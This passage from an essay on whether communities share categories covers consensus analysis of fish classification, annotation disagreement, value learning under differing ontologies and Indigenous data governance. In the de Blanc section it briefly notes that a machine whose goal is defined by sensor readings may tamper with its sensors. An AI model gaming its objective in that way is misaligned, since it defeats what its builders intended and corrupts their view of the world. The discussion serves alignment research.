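For the triads, Renck and colleagues randomly selected 45 of the people who had made lists: 15 fishermen, 15 women who fish or gather shellfish, and 15 people with other occupations. Each judged 30 triads of photographs showing ten kinds of fish. Anyone who still could not choose after returning to a triad could say that the fish were all very similar or all very different instead of guessing.

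The ratio of the two largest eigenvalues was 1.563. The main pattern accounted for 19.86% of the variation and the next for 12.07%, which implies a ratio of 1.65, but either figure is far below 3. Some people also had negative loadings. Renck and colleagues concluded that the village has no single model for grouping fish. Answers did vary systematically with gender, and even more clearly with occupation. Most people grouped fish by appearance, but some used flavour, price, where the fish live or how hard they are to catch.

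Results from other places show how low the ratio is:

| Place and subject | Task | People | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guatemala, contagious diseases | yes or no | 24 | 8.6 |
| Wisconsin, freshwater fish | sorting into piles | 32 | 7.6 |
| Zinacantán, trees | free list | 130 | 6.0 |
| United States, general knowledge | true or false | 41 | 5.1 |
| Siribinha, fish | triads | 45 | 1.6 |
| Guatemala, hot and cold remedies | yes or no | 23 | 1.2 |

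The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. In Zinacantán, Ross and Medin counted two people as agreeing about a tree if neither had mentioned it. There are reasons to do this, but most people left out most of the 71 trees, and agreement fell sharply when the researchers counted only trees that both people had named.

The choice of fish probably lowered the ratio in Siribinha. Renck and colleagues picked ten of the 33 salient kinds at random, and the ten came from seven biological families. Only four of the 45 possible pairs are from the same family, so at least 22 of the 30 triads showed fish from three different families. Choosing the odd one out of a snook, a jack and a mackerel is a bit like choosing it from a dog, a horse and a rabbit. People might answer differently even if they all sorted animals in the same way. The village's most salient kinds included several types of *bagre*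 (catfish) and three of *robalo* (snook), but the test had only one of each. Renck and colleagues expect that a test with more fish would have shown clusters of catfish and snook, though not enough agreement for a consensus. They couldn't run one because a pilot took about 50 minutes and tired people out.

The photographs also favour people who sort fish by appearance over those who sort by taste or behaviour, even though the researchers kept the camera at the same distance so that a big fish looked big.

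The researchers had also merged some of the villagers' names before doing the analysis. People used *saúna* for a small *tainha* and *pescada selvagem* for a large *pescada amarela*, so each pair was treated as one to avoid inflating the number of kinds of fish. This makes sense for counting species, but the study was about whether villagers share categories, and the merging removed a distinction that many of them may share, between small and large mullet.

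The evidence from Siribinha therefore gives developers good reason not to assume that a village of 500 people shares one way of grouping fish, though it is weaker support for concluding that the village really lacks one.

### Where one community stops and another starts

A researcher also has to decide whose answers to put in the same table. Serrao and Nayak (2026), in *Variations in vernacular naming of important species across three fishing villages*, showed 56 photographs of fish to 108 people around Chilika Lagoon in eastern India. They collected 753 names, many of which were variant pronunciations, such as *khuranti* and *khuranta* for one kind of seabream. Names did not vary significantly with age or gender, but they did vary between villages. For one fish, *Siganus javus*, 33 of 36 people in one village said *samadho*, while 25 of 36 in another said *ghira*. Analysing the two villages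 together would make it look as if people disagreed about what to call this fish, when most people in each village agreed with their neighbours. (They may also recognise exactly the same kind of fish under both names.)

Serrao and Nayak marked the answers against a published list of local names. Under their rules, a name missing from the list could count as "uncertain" at best, however many people used it. The list gives *aswa* for one species of tongue sole, but 25 of 36 people in one village called it *patmacha* or something similar. The consensus model builds its answer key from people's own responses, so it would have made *patmacha* the correct answer for that village.

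### Majority votes and the "ground truth"

AI developers face the same problem whenever annotators disagree. They usually resolve it by majority vote, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how researchers produce "ground truth", the labels they treat as correct. Dawid and Skene's method is closer to the consensus model but, unlike that model, allows a person to be good at recognising some categories and bad at others.

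The consensus model includes a test of whether there is one true answer, but voting and Dawid–Skene do not. An anthropologist who gets a ratio of 1.6 on that test has a reason to stop and investigate. A developer who runs Dawid–Skene on the same people's labels still gets a complete set of "true" labels and an estimate of each annotator's errors.

However, the estimated errors can suggest that annotators are using different categories. Suppose seven annotators label every mullet *tainha*, and three label the small ones *saúna*. The program will probably estimate that the three often mistake *tainha* for *saúna*. Careless annotators would make different mistakes, so three who all make the same unusual one are more likely to be following a rule. A developer could notice this pattern in the table of errors.

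Munir and colleagues argue that anyone who treats annotators as "noisy sensors" mistakes different viewpoints for error. They describe several alternatives, including jury learning, in which the developer chooses the make-up of a panel of annotators and a program predicts the panel's verdict. In one study, changing the panel changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Other methods keep the spread of answers instead of a single label.

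These are improvements, but a spread of answers still leaves out who gave each one. If every item in a dataset splits 60 to 40, there could be two groups that each answer consistently, or everyone could be wavering. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know which answers came from the same person.

Munir and colleagues also go too far when they treat ground truth as a fallacy. The question of who starred in *Spartacus* has a correct answer, and in the students' quiz, treating dissent as error gave the right answer 39 times out of 40. Their review doesn't measure how often developers wrongly discard disagreement, because they chose papers using search terms that included "epistemic justice" as well as "ground truth".

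### Models with several answer keys

If people fall into stable groups, a model can give each group its own key. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, built on earlier models of this kind with one that they named iDLC-CCT. It deals with ratings on a scale, such as how healthy a food is. In simplified form, person *i* in group *v* rates item *k* as

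*rating = a_i × (T_vk + error) + b_i*

*T_vk* is the group's shared answer, and the error tends to be larger for less competent people and harder items. The numbers *a_i* and *b_i* describe how the person uses the scale. Someone who rates everything a little high has a large *b_i*, so the model can still group that person with people who have the same opinions but rate more strictly.

The model estimates the number of groups from the ratings while assigning each person to a group, so the researcher doesn't have to set that number in advance. It can also predict a group's answer about something that nobody has rated. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers in which a neural network has encoded what a food or a joke is like, and learns how much weight each group gives to each number. If a group rates apples and pears as healthy, the model can make a decent guess about plums.

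Gürkan and Suchow applied it to 40 datasets on subjects including food, risk, humour and first impressions of faces. A single key was not the best fit for any of them, and the average number of groups was 4.82. Laypeople's ratings of food produced two groups, and ratings of jokes produced twelve. In 23 of the datasets, at least half the people belonged to one group.

Using several keys instead of one improved prediction only modestly, raising the average share of variation explained in ratings of new items from 33% to 41%, so the evidence against a single true label is weaker than it looks. Models of this type can also split off small groups that don't correspond to anything outside the data. The groups that Gürkan and Suchow call "cultures" are sets of people with similar ratings, who may have nothing else in common.

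The model would have two further problems in a fishing village. It assigns each person to one group, but a fisher may sort fish by species at the market and by whether they are *carregado* when someone at home is ill. It also measures how alike items are using embeddings from a network trained on other people's text or pictures. If those embeddings contain nothing related to what makes a fish *carregado*, the model will have trouble extending the category to a new fish, however consistently the villagers apply it.

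### Language models as survey respondents

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies the older form of consensus analysis, with one answer key, to language models. It uses 146 questions in 12 subject areas from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs and values. Of its ten countries, it classes Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as "single-culture" because they scored low on an index of ethnic diversity, and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as "multi-culture".

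They used six wordings of the prompt to ask ten models how someone from each country would answer, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3 and 3.1 (70B), three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3 32B, Qwen 7B and Phi-3. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for those.

Pothugunta and Lalor then counted how often the models' consensus answers matched those of real respondents. They also calculated the share of variation that the main pattern explained in each group, and subtracted the people's share from the models' share. A positive difference means that the models' answers were more alike than the people's.

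| Subject | Countries | Matching answers | Difference in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | single-culture | 88% | +0.12 |
| | multi-culture | 80% | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | single-culture | 48% | +0.15 |
| | multi-culture | 36% | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | single-culture | 36% | −0.31 |
| | multi-culture | 44% | −0.03 |

They describe three patterns. On corruption and religion, the models mostly matched the human consensus but exaggerated it ("consensus inflation"). On science and economics, the models agreed with one another, but often on answers that differed from people's ("heterogeneity gap"). On happiness and well-being in the single-culture countries, the models did not match people's answers and agreed with one another less than people did ("consensus gap").

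The exaggerated agreement is a warning to anyone who wants to replace a survey with a chatbot, but the prompts explain some of it. A model asked how "someone from Peru" would answer will naturally describe a typical Peruvian, and sixty descriptions of a typical person should vary less than a population does. Matching was also easier on the corruption questions, which had four possible answers, than on the science questions, which had ten.

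The method has a more serious problem with divided countries. Pothugunta and Lalor ignored the sign of each person's loading when they calculated competence, so someone whose answers ran exactly opposite to the main pattern could score as high as someone who followed it. They then averaged the answers, weighted by competence, so a country split between 1 and 10 on a ten-point scale could have a "consensus" of 5 or 6.

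They also took the survey's concepts as given. The questions under "happiness and well-being" asked how often in the past year the respondent's family had gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. Those questions have no shared answer key. A Peruvian who went hungry and one who didn't can mean the same thing by "hungry". But if most people had enough to eat, the analysis will tend to give the one who went hungry a lower score for cultural competence.

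### Who can answer for a divided community?

If a community shares one answer key, a few people with high competence can supply its answers. If fishermen and shellfish gatherers have different keys, averaging their answers may produce groups that nobody uses. A model with several keys can identify the different views in the village and who holds them, but it can't determine which of those people may speak for the others, which is a matter of political representation.

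Even with a single answer key, the person with the highest competence score may not be the one who knows most, because the score measures how closely a person's answers follow the shared pattern. Renck and colleagues cite research in which experts on fish varied more in their answers than novices did, because experts have learned more ways to organise the subject. An old fisher who knows five ways of grouping fish could easily score lower than a neighbour who knows only the usual one.

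High agreement also doesn't show that a question reflects how people classify things. If a researcher asked everyone in Siribinha whether each kind of fish grows longer than a person's hand, the answers would probably pass every test for a single answer key, even if nobody there sorts fish that way. People who find a question meaningless may leave it blank, and those blanks would be some of the best evidence that the categories don't fit. Pothugunta and Lalor removed respondents with missing answers before their analysis because their method needs a complete table.

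## What goes wrong when an AI learns values in the wrong categories?

An AI that learns values by watching what people do, or by asking them to rank outcomes, may get no warning that its categories differ from theirs. It interprets every choice using the categories it already has, so if people were using different ones, it can learn to pursue something that none of them wanted. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act on human values, have described this problem in several ways, mostly in cases with one person and one machine.

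### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows him pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world no lower than the others. When pictures from another world include a news report about mass graves, he ranks that world low. The AI could conclude that he objects to mass killing only when it is reported in the news.

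More pictures would help but wouldn't remove the difficulty, because people care about how things are, not only how they look. Wentworth wants strangers to be happy even if he never meets them, and what looks like a smile in a photograph may be a grimace. Happiness here is a latent variable, a part of a model of the world that nobody observes directly. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light. Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables in people's own models, and that these may have no counterpart anywhere else. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. Convincing that person that the ghosts are happy would not fulfil the wish, and it is unclear what would if ghosts don't exist.

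This leaves a helpful AI with two bad options. If it plans with the person's model, its predictions will be wrong wherever that model is wrong. If it plans with its own, the things that the person values may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a variable in someone's head, and to define "corresponds". Wentworth doubts that ghosts have a counterpart but thinks that "tree" does. Examining one tree tells you about other trees, and even an alien could notice that. (The idea is close to Ludwig's property clusters.)

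If the AI instead asked people to rank its planned actions, they would have to foresee the consequences, and some plans would not fit into their model of the world at all. A premodern thinker, for instance, might have been unable to understand genetic engineering.

### When an agent changes its own ontology

Nine years earlier, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had described a similar problem inside a single machine. Suppose a machine has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to things its model no longer contains, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

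De Blanc proposes to translate the goal from the old ontology into the new one. Let *U* be the utility of each state in the old ontology, and let *φ* map each state in the new ontology to the old state it corresponds to, or to probabilities for several. Applying *φ* and then *U* gives a utility for every new state. Defining the goal by the machine's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the room, and a machine that only has to produce certain readings may tamper with its sensors.

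To find *φ*, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let either model substitute for the other. If you translate a new state into the old ontology, predict an action's effect with the old model, and translate the result back, you should get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

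De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched ten times from random starting points for a map between the two versions of the corridor. The best map matched each end to the corresponding end, and the middle of the five places to the second and third old places with a probability of about one half each. After translation, the goal was still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

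But this goal was easy to translate, because the agent's senses pick out the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would have given the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle place a utility of 0.496. Whether these utilities are right depends on why someone wanted the agent in the third place, which the map doesn't take into account.

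De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computing to use on large ontologies. He also assumes that the new ontology is more accurate than the old one, but when two communities describe the same river differently, neither description has replaced the other.

### Alice and the unlocked building

People also act on incomplete, simplified pictures of everyday situations, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call construals in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. If a man who has never heard of bike lanes stands in one, an observer who doesn't realize this might infer that he wants to get hit by a bicycle.

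Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. The observer sees someone's path, *ζ*, and estimates the rewards, *R*, that the person attaches to each action in each situation:

*P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". *P(R)* is how likely those rewards seemed beforehand, and *P(ζ | R)* is how likely someone with those rewards would be to take that path. To calculate it, the standard method assumes that the person plans using the true dynamics, *T*, the facts about where each action leads. Rane and colleagues add a second unknown, *T̃*, for where the person thinks each action leads, and infer the two together:

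*P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)*

In one example, Alice wants coffee. She strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know about this route, so she goes to the restaurant. The standard method assumes she does and concludes that she prefers fast food.

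An example with invented numbers shows how the joint method does better. Suppose Alice can choose between a bakery and a restaurant. If she thinks she can reach both, she goes to the one she prefers 95% of the time. If she thinks she can't reach the bakery, she always goes to the restaurant.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the building | Chance of choosing the restaurant, bakery in courtyard | Chance of choosing the bakery, both on the street |
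| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bakery | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| bakery | no | 1 | 0.95 |
| restaurant | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| restaurant | no | 1 | 0.05 |

After one trip to the restaurant, the standard method uses only the rows where she knows about the building, and gives a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery. If all four rows were equally likely beforehand, the joint method gives (0.05 + 1) / 3, or 35%. This is closer but still wrong, because a single trip cannot separate what she wants from what she knows. If she then chooses the restaurant in another neighbourhood with a closed courtyard, but the bakery in a third neighbourhood where both shops are on the street, the joint method's estimate rises to 91%. The standard method's estimate stays at 5%, because it treats the bakery trip as cancelling one of the two restaurant trips.

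Rane and colleagues tested both methods on three small mazes, using simulated walkers who either did or didn't know that they could pass through certain light blue squares. The methods did about equally well when the walker knew this. They gave different results for a walker who didn't know it and preferred a pink goal. In two of the mazes, the only way to reach that goal was through the squares, so the walker reached it in just one maze. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the standard method confidently inferred the opposite.

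The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. Between 98% and 99% answered correctly in the three easier scenarios, where the walker always went to the preferred goal, and 70% did in the hard one. The joint method's inferences correlated with people's answers at 0.97 and the standard method's at 0.76, though both correlations come from only four scenarios. The instructions had told people that walkers might not notice the squares and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. So the experiment shows that most people can reason about someone else's construal after a strong hint, though 30% still got the hard scenario wrong.

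### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the choice of method can matter. It applies to the difference in total reward, on the true task, between acting on the standard method's inferences and acting on those of a method that allows for the construal:

*gap ≤ γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × largest mismatch in dynamics*

Here |*R*|max is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in a single step. The discount rate, *γ*, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the true probabilities of an action's results and the probabilities in the person's construal. If an action succeeds 90% of the time and the person thinks it succeeds 80% of the time, the mismatch is 0.1 for success plus 0.1 for failure, or 0.2.

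With |*R*|max = 1 and a largest mismatch of 0.2, the limit is 0.4 at *γ* = 0.5, which is informative because total values then lie between −2 and 2. At *γ* = 0.9 the limit is 18, which rules out almost nothing because total values then lie between −10 and 10 and can't differ by more than 20.

The formula is no use for Alice. She is certain the building's door will stop her, but it is certain to let her through, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible. The limit is then 4 at *γ* = 0.5, which equals the greatest difference that could occur, and 180 at *γ* = 0.9. Rane and colleagues take the formula to mean that the risk grows quickly when the future matters more, but an upper limit cannot show that harm occurs. The evidence for harm is the maze where the standard method got the walker's preference backwards.

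### Ignorance or a different ontology?

Alice is missing a fact, and would probably be glad to hear it. In the formalism, every gap is of this kind. *T* is the truth, which the observer knows, and *T̃* is a simpler version of it. Both versions contain the same situations and actions, and the rewards attach to those. The method can therefore represent someone who thinks a door is locked, but not someone who doesn't divide the place into streets and buildings. Rane and colleagues' other examples are similar, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible.

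Some women in north-eastern Brazil call the babassu palm their mother. If one of them refused to sell a palm for a high price, the standard method would infer that she values standing palms highly, which is roughly right but leaves out why. The joint method could instead infer that she values money as much as anyone else but doesn't know what the palm is worth. It may favor this explanation if its list of possible construals contains only simplified versions of the developer's own model. The AI might then act on the values it thinks she would have if she knew better. Nobody has tested such a case, so this is an inference from how the formalism works. Telling people the missing fact would often show which explanation is right. Alice would change her route, while the woman would presumably still refuse to sell.

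*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a more philosophical paper, groups together cases where one person lacks a concept that another has and cases where two people disagree about what there is to explain. A young child who sees the same amount of juice go into a tall glass and a wide one will say that the tall glass holds more, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. Followers of Aristotle and Newton can both talk about "motion", but Aristotelian physics explains changes of quality and Newtonian physics explains how projectiles move, so neither side can assess the other's claims by its own standards.

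The paper concludes that AI systems should understand the world through the concepts humans use. It argues that people have far more in common with one another than with machines. That is plausible, but developers would still have to decide whose concepts to use when people differ.

### One river, two communities

Wentworth, de Blanc, and Rane and colleagues don't work out how an AI should combine the values of communities with different ontologies, but we can infer one difficulty from their work. If two communities' values depend on different variables, a developer who wants to average their scores must first translate at least one set of values, and the choice of translation can determine the result.

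Suppose two communities live beside a river, and an AI has to recommend either a dam or a set of pumps. One community farms and treats the river as a resource. It scores each plan by how much water reaches its fields, giving the dam 8 out of 10 and the pumps 5. The other community regards the river as a relative and judges each plan by whether it treats the river as a relative should be treated. The developer's model of the river has no variable for this, so the developer chooses a proxy.

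| What stands in for treating the river well | Dam | Pumps | Average with the farmers' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much water flows in the dry season | 7 | 3 | dam 7.5, pumps 4 |
| Whether the river runs unbroken to the sea | 0 | 10 | dam 4, pumps 7.5 |
| Whether anyone asked the river's permission | 0 | 0 | dam 4, pumps 2.5 |

The dam does well on dry-season flow because it stores winter rain and releases it in summer, while the pumps take water when the river is lowest. It does badly on the unbroken run to the sea because it blocks the river. Members of the community might mention dry-season flow, the run to the sea or permission, but the pumps win only if the developer picks the run to the sea. If the developer picks permission, the community objects equally to both plans, so its scores cancel out and the farmers decide alone. Surveying more people would not help, since every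 new answer would be translated the same way.

Averaging also treats any loss as something that a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for. The farmers may accept this about water, but few people think that a high enough price would make it right to sell their grandmother. A score of 0 from the second community may mean "never", and an average has no way to record that. (Adding up different people's scores is contentious even when they share all their categories, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. That is a separate problem.)

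De Blanc's map suggests a better direction for the translation, from the new model's states into the old model's terms, which leaves the original values unchanged. For the river, this would mean describing each plan as something people do to a relative, then letting the community judge it. The developer would need the community's help to write these descriptions, and its members might not all agree on them.

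### Do capable learners arrive at the same concepts?

All this would matter much less if any sufficiently capable learner ended up with roughly the same concepts. Wentworth thinks this is largely true, because the world contains patterns useful to any mind that has to make predictions. Alignment researchers call this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of it for learners who make the same predictions about two things that they can both observe. A concept is a "natural latent" if you can work it out from either thing alone and if, once you know it, studying one thing tells you nothing more about the other. For two separate portions of gas in a container, temperature nearly meets both conditions. If one learner has such a concept, you can also work it out from the other learner's concepts, as long as those fully explain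 how the two things are related, because any information present in both things must also be present in whatever explains the connection between them. They also prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only roughly met. Suppose one learner tracks a coin's bias, and another tracks only whether heads or tails came up more often in 1,000 flips. Two batches of 1,000 flips will nearly always have the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about which side came up more often, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

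The theorem applies only when a natural latent exists, and some pairs of observations have none. A river's volume is probably close to a natural latent, because gauges a short distance apart give nearly the same estimate. No gauge can show that the river is a relative, but two ceremonies might both show that a community treats it as one, so an AI that predicts people well would probably learn this concept as a fact about people. Convergence on concepts doesn't determine whether the AI gives that relationship any weight when it scores a dam.

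Experience also affects which concepts people share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) points out that English and Chinese speakers can match their words for "horse" with one line in a dictionary, but explaining horses to people who have never encountered one takes a long description. On this account, people will converge on concepts like water, which everyone knows, but not necessarily on a class of mushrooms that is useful only in the highlands of Chiapas.

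### What AI models have in common

The best recent evidence for convergence comes from comparing AI models with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test it, researchers take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each captioned picture, they find the ten other pictures that an image model represents as most similar to it and the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. They then count how many of those ten captions belong to those ten pictures.

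Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 204 pairs of models and corrected for larger models scoring higher on similarity by chance. The correction cut the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

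Even the agreement about neighbours is modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Back into Plato's Cave* that an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among the 1,024 items, where chance would give about 1%. When they searched among 15 million items, the figure fell to 0.8%. In their illustration, an image model matches a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. Both models have the category of cars but organise it differently. That shared category is at roughly the level of generality where different peoples agree best about plants and animals.

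Other researchers dispute how far the agreement goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links all the items into a single network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible. Better models agreed more about which items the links join, but much less about the distances, and the paper interprets this as global convergence. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the network mostly repeats the local result. It also finds that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend that other ways of comparing the models preserve. The drop that Koepke and colleagues report is at least partly due to a stricter test, since the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out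 of 1,024. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

These studies give only indirect evidence about whether communities converge. The models learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, so the models may agree because those people already shared categories. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* gives more direct evidence by comparing people.

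In that 2026 paper, researchers built a separate representation from each person's brain scans and looked for a rotation that would turn one person's representation into another's, without using matching pictures. But similar brain responses to pictures would not show that people group things the same way. The fishers in Wisconsin knew the same fish but sorted them differently.

### Coining words and keeping models separate

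In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that larger models won't by themselves close the gap between human and machine concepts. They expect machines that outperform people to form more concepts that people lack. One example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, helped by a move no expert expected. They propose coining new words for concepts that people and machines don't share.

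The researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and collect pairs of answers to prompts that contain it, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain it. They taught Google's Gemma a word for varied answers and had it guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 guesses. Its guesses varied much more when the prompt included the word, and its chances rose sharply.

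A community could in principle teach a model *carregado* this way, using pairs of good and bad advice about which fish to eat after childbirth. This would avoid translating the category into biological families. But variety and length are simple compared with *carregado*, and because the rest of the model stays fixed, learning the new word won't add any knowledge the model lacks about the fish of Siribinha. The community would also have to decide which advice is good.

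Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, proposes keeping different groups' models of the world separate. He argues that people who see the same events can reasonably worry about different things, and that each group may notice errors the others miss. Merging the models would lose these differences. Instead, an AI should translate between the models well enough for each group to work with what the others say, and report what the translation leaves out, which he calls transformation loss. In the river example, the AI would tell the farmers that "dry-season flow" omits the question of permission, rather than average the scores without telling them.

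This research programme has not yet produced a working method. To measure the loss, someone has to say what matters in the original, and a developer who doesn't know that permission matters will not notice that it is missing. Even if a good translation lets the two communities understand each other's objections perfectly, they still need a way to decide between the dam and the pumps.

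## Who has the right to decide the categories?

If the community that regards the river as a relative is an Indigenous people, it can appeal to Indigenous data governance as well as to the philosophical argument for ontological self-determination. Indigenous data governance means the rules by which Indigenous peoples control data about their people, lands and knowledge. Indigenous organisations have written such rules since 1998, and many of the later ones cite a declaration that the United Nations adopted in 2007.

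Control over data doesn't automatically include control over categories. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, describes a programme to digitise land records in India that dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities because it failed to account for land they hold collectively. The example comes from an outside group's submission and includes no figures, but it is plausible. If a database allows only one owner per plot, a village that holds land collectively gains little from access to the database or a right to consent unless it can also change how the database records ownership.

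### Four sets of rules

The United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has the highest standing. More than 140 states voted for it in the General Assembly. Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United States voted against it but later reversed their positions. Articles 3 and 4 give Indigenous peoples the right to self-determination and to self-government in their "internal and local affairs". Article 31 gives them the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge, including knowledge of the properties of plants and animals.

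The Declaration isn't a treaty, and Article 38 leaves it to states to pass the necessary laws. The Declaration also doesn't mention data. The Expert Mechanism, a body of seven independent experts who advise the UN's Human Rights Council, finds rights over data in 13 of its articles but calls those rights "implied".

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. These principles apply to First Nations, one of the three groups of Indigenous peoples in Canada, along with Inuit and Métis. The First Nations Information Governance Centre writes in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* that the committee behind a health survey drew up the first three in 1998. Under OCAP, a First Nation owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It can control research from start to finish and see data about itself wherever they are held. The committee added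 possession slightly later, because a people that physically holds its data can enforce the other three.

OCAP isn't a law either. The centre trademarked the name after finding that researchers and others were distorting the principles, but the trademark doesn't protect anyone's data. OCAP has practical force where First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research and signed data-sharing agreements. A university that wants to work in one of these communities has to accept its terms, but a company can copy old reports about the community from the internet without going through the committee.

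The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Researchers drafted the principles at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, partly in response to FAIR, a set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them, consent to its collection and use, and judge for themselves what counts as harm. Universities and agencies adopt CARE voluntarily. In the Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), CARE's drafters call it a minimum standard and say that a people's own rules take priority where they exist.

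New Zealand (Aotearoa in Māori) has the most developed national version. *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), by Te Mana Raraunga, a network that campaigns for Māori rights in data, covers any digital information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. Under the principles, Māori should control such data from creation to reuse, and the data should stay in the country whenever possible. The network holds that Māori have these rights because they are an Indigenous people with unique relationships to land, water and the natural world, and that the rights are recognised by both the Declaration and the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The principles have no legal force of their own. The longer *Māori data governance model* (Kukutai and colleagues, 2023) turns similar ideas into actions for government agencies,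 but as guidance.

### Which clauses cover classification?

Most of the clauses in these texts concern access, consent and benefit. A few come closer to classification:

| Text | Closest words |
| --- | --- |
| United Nations, Article 13 | right to "designate and retain their own names for communities, places and persons" |
| United Nations, Article 33 | right to "determine their own identity or membership" |
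| OCAP | control over how information is "stored, interpreted, used, or shared" |
| CARE, authority to control | power to determine how peoples, lands and knowledges "are represented and identified within data" |
| Māori data sovereignty, principle 2.2 | data "collected and coded using categories that prioritise Māori needs and aspirations" |

Article 13 of the Declaration covers names, so a people could object to a map that gives its mountain a settler's name. Article 33 covers membership, so a people could object to a system that decides from photographs who its members are. Neither article extends to kinds of things, such as a class of mushrooms or fish. Article 13 also protects languages and philosophies, so Tzeltal speakers are entitled to go on using *tsa' wakax* and to teach it to their children, but this does not entitle them to have a developer include the class in its label space.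 One can reasonably argue from Article 31 that people do not really control their knowledge if someone else decides how to divide it up, but this goes beyond the article's wording.

OCAP has no clause on classification, but it may affect classification more than its wording suggests, because control extends to planning, and whoever plans a survey writes the list of answers. A First Nation that runs its own health survey can choose its own categories of illness without further permission. If it only has access to somebody else's survey, it can explain the results under the word "interpreted", but only after respondents have answered using categories somebody else chose.

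CARE goes further by saying that a people should determine how its knowledge is "represented and identified" in data, which would seem to require a say in the categories. The phrase could also mean only that a dataset should name the people it came from and portray them fairly, but later documents support the broader reading. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* (2023) includes a right to define "lifeways of knowing and being", including how data represent them, and a right to reclaim "data labels". It doesn't define a data label, which could be a heading in an archive or an annotation for training a model. The 2025 communiqué includes conceptualisation, the stage of deciding what the data will be about, in data governance.

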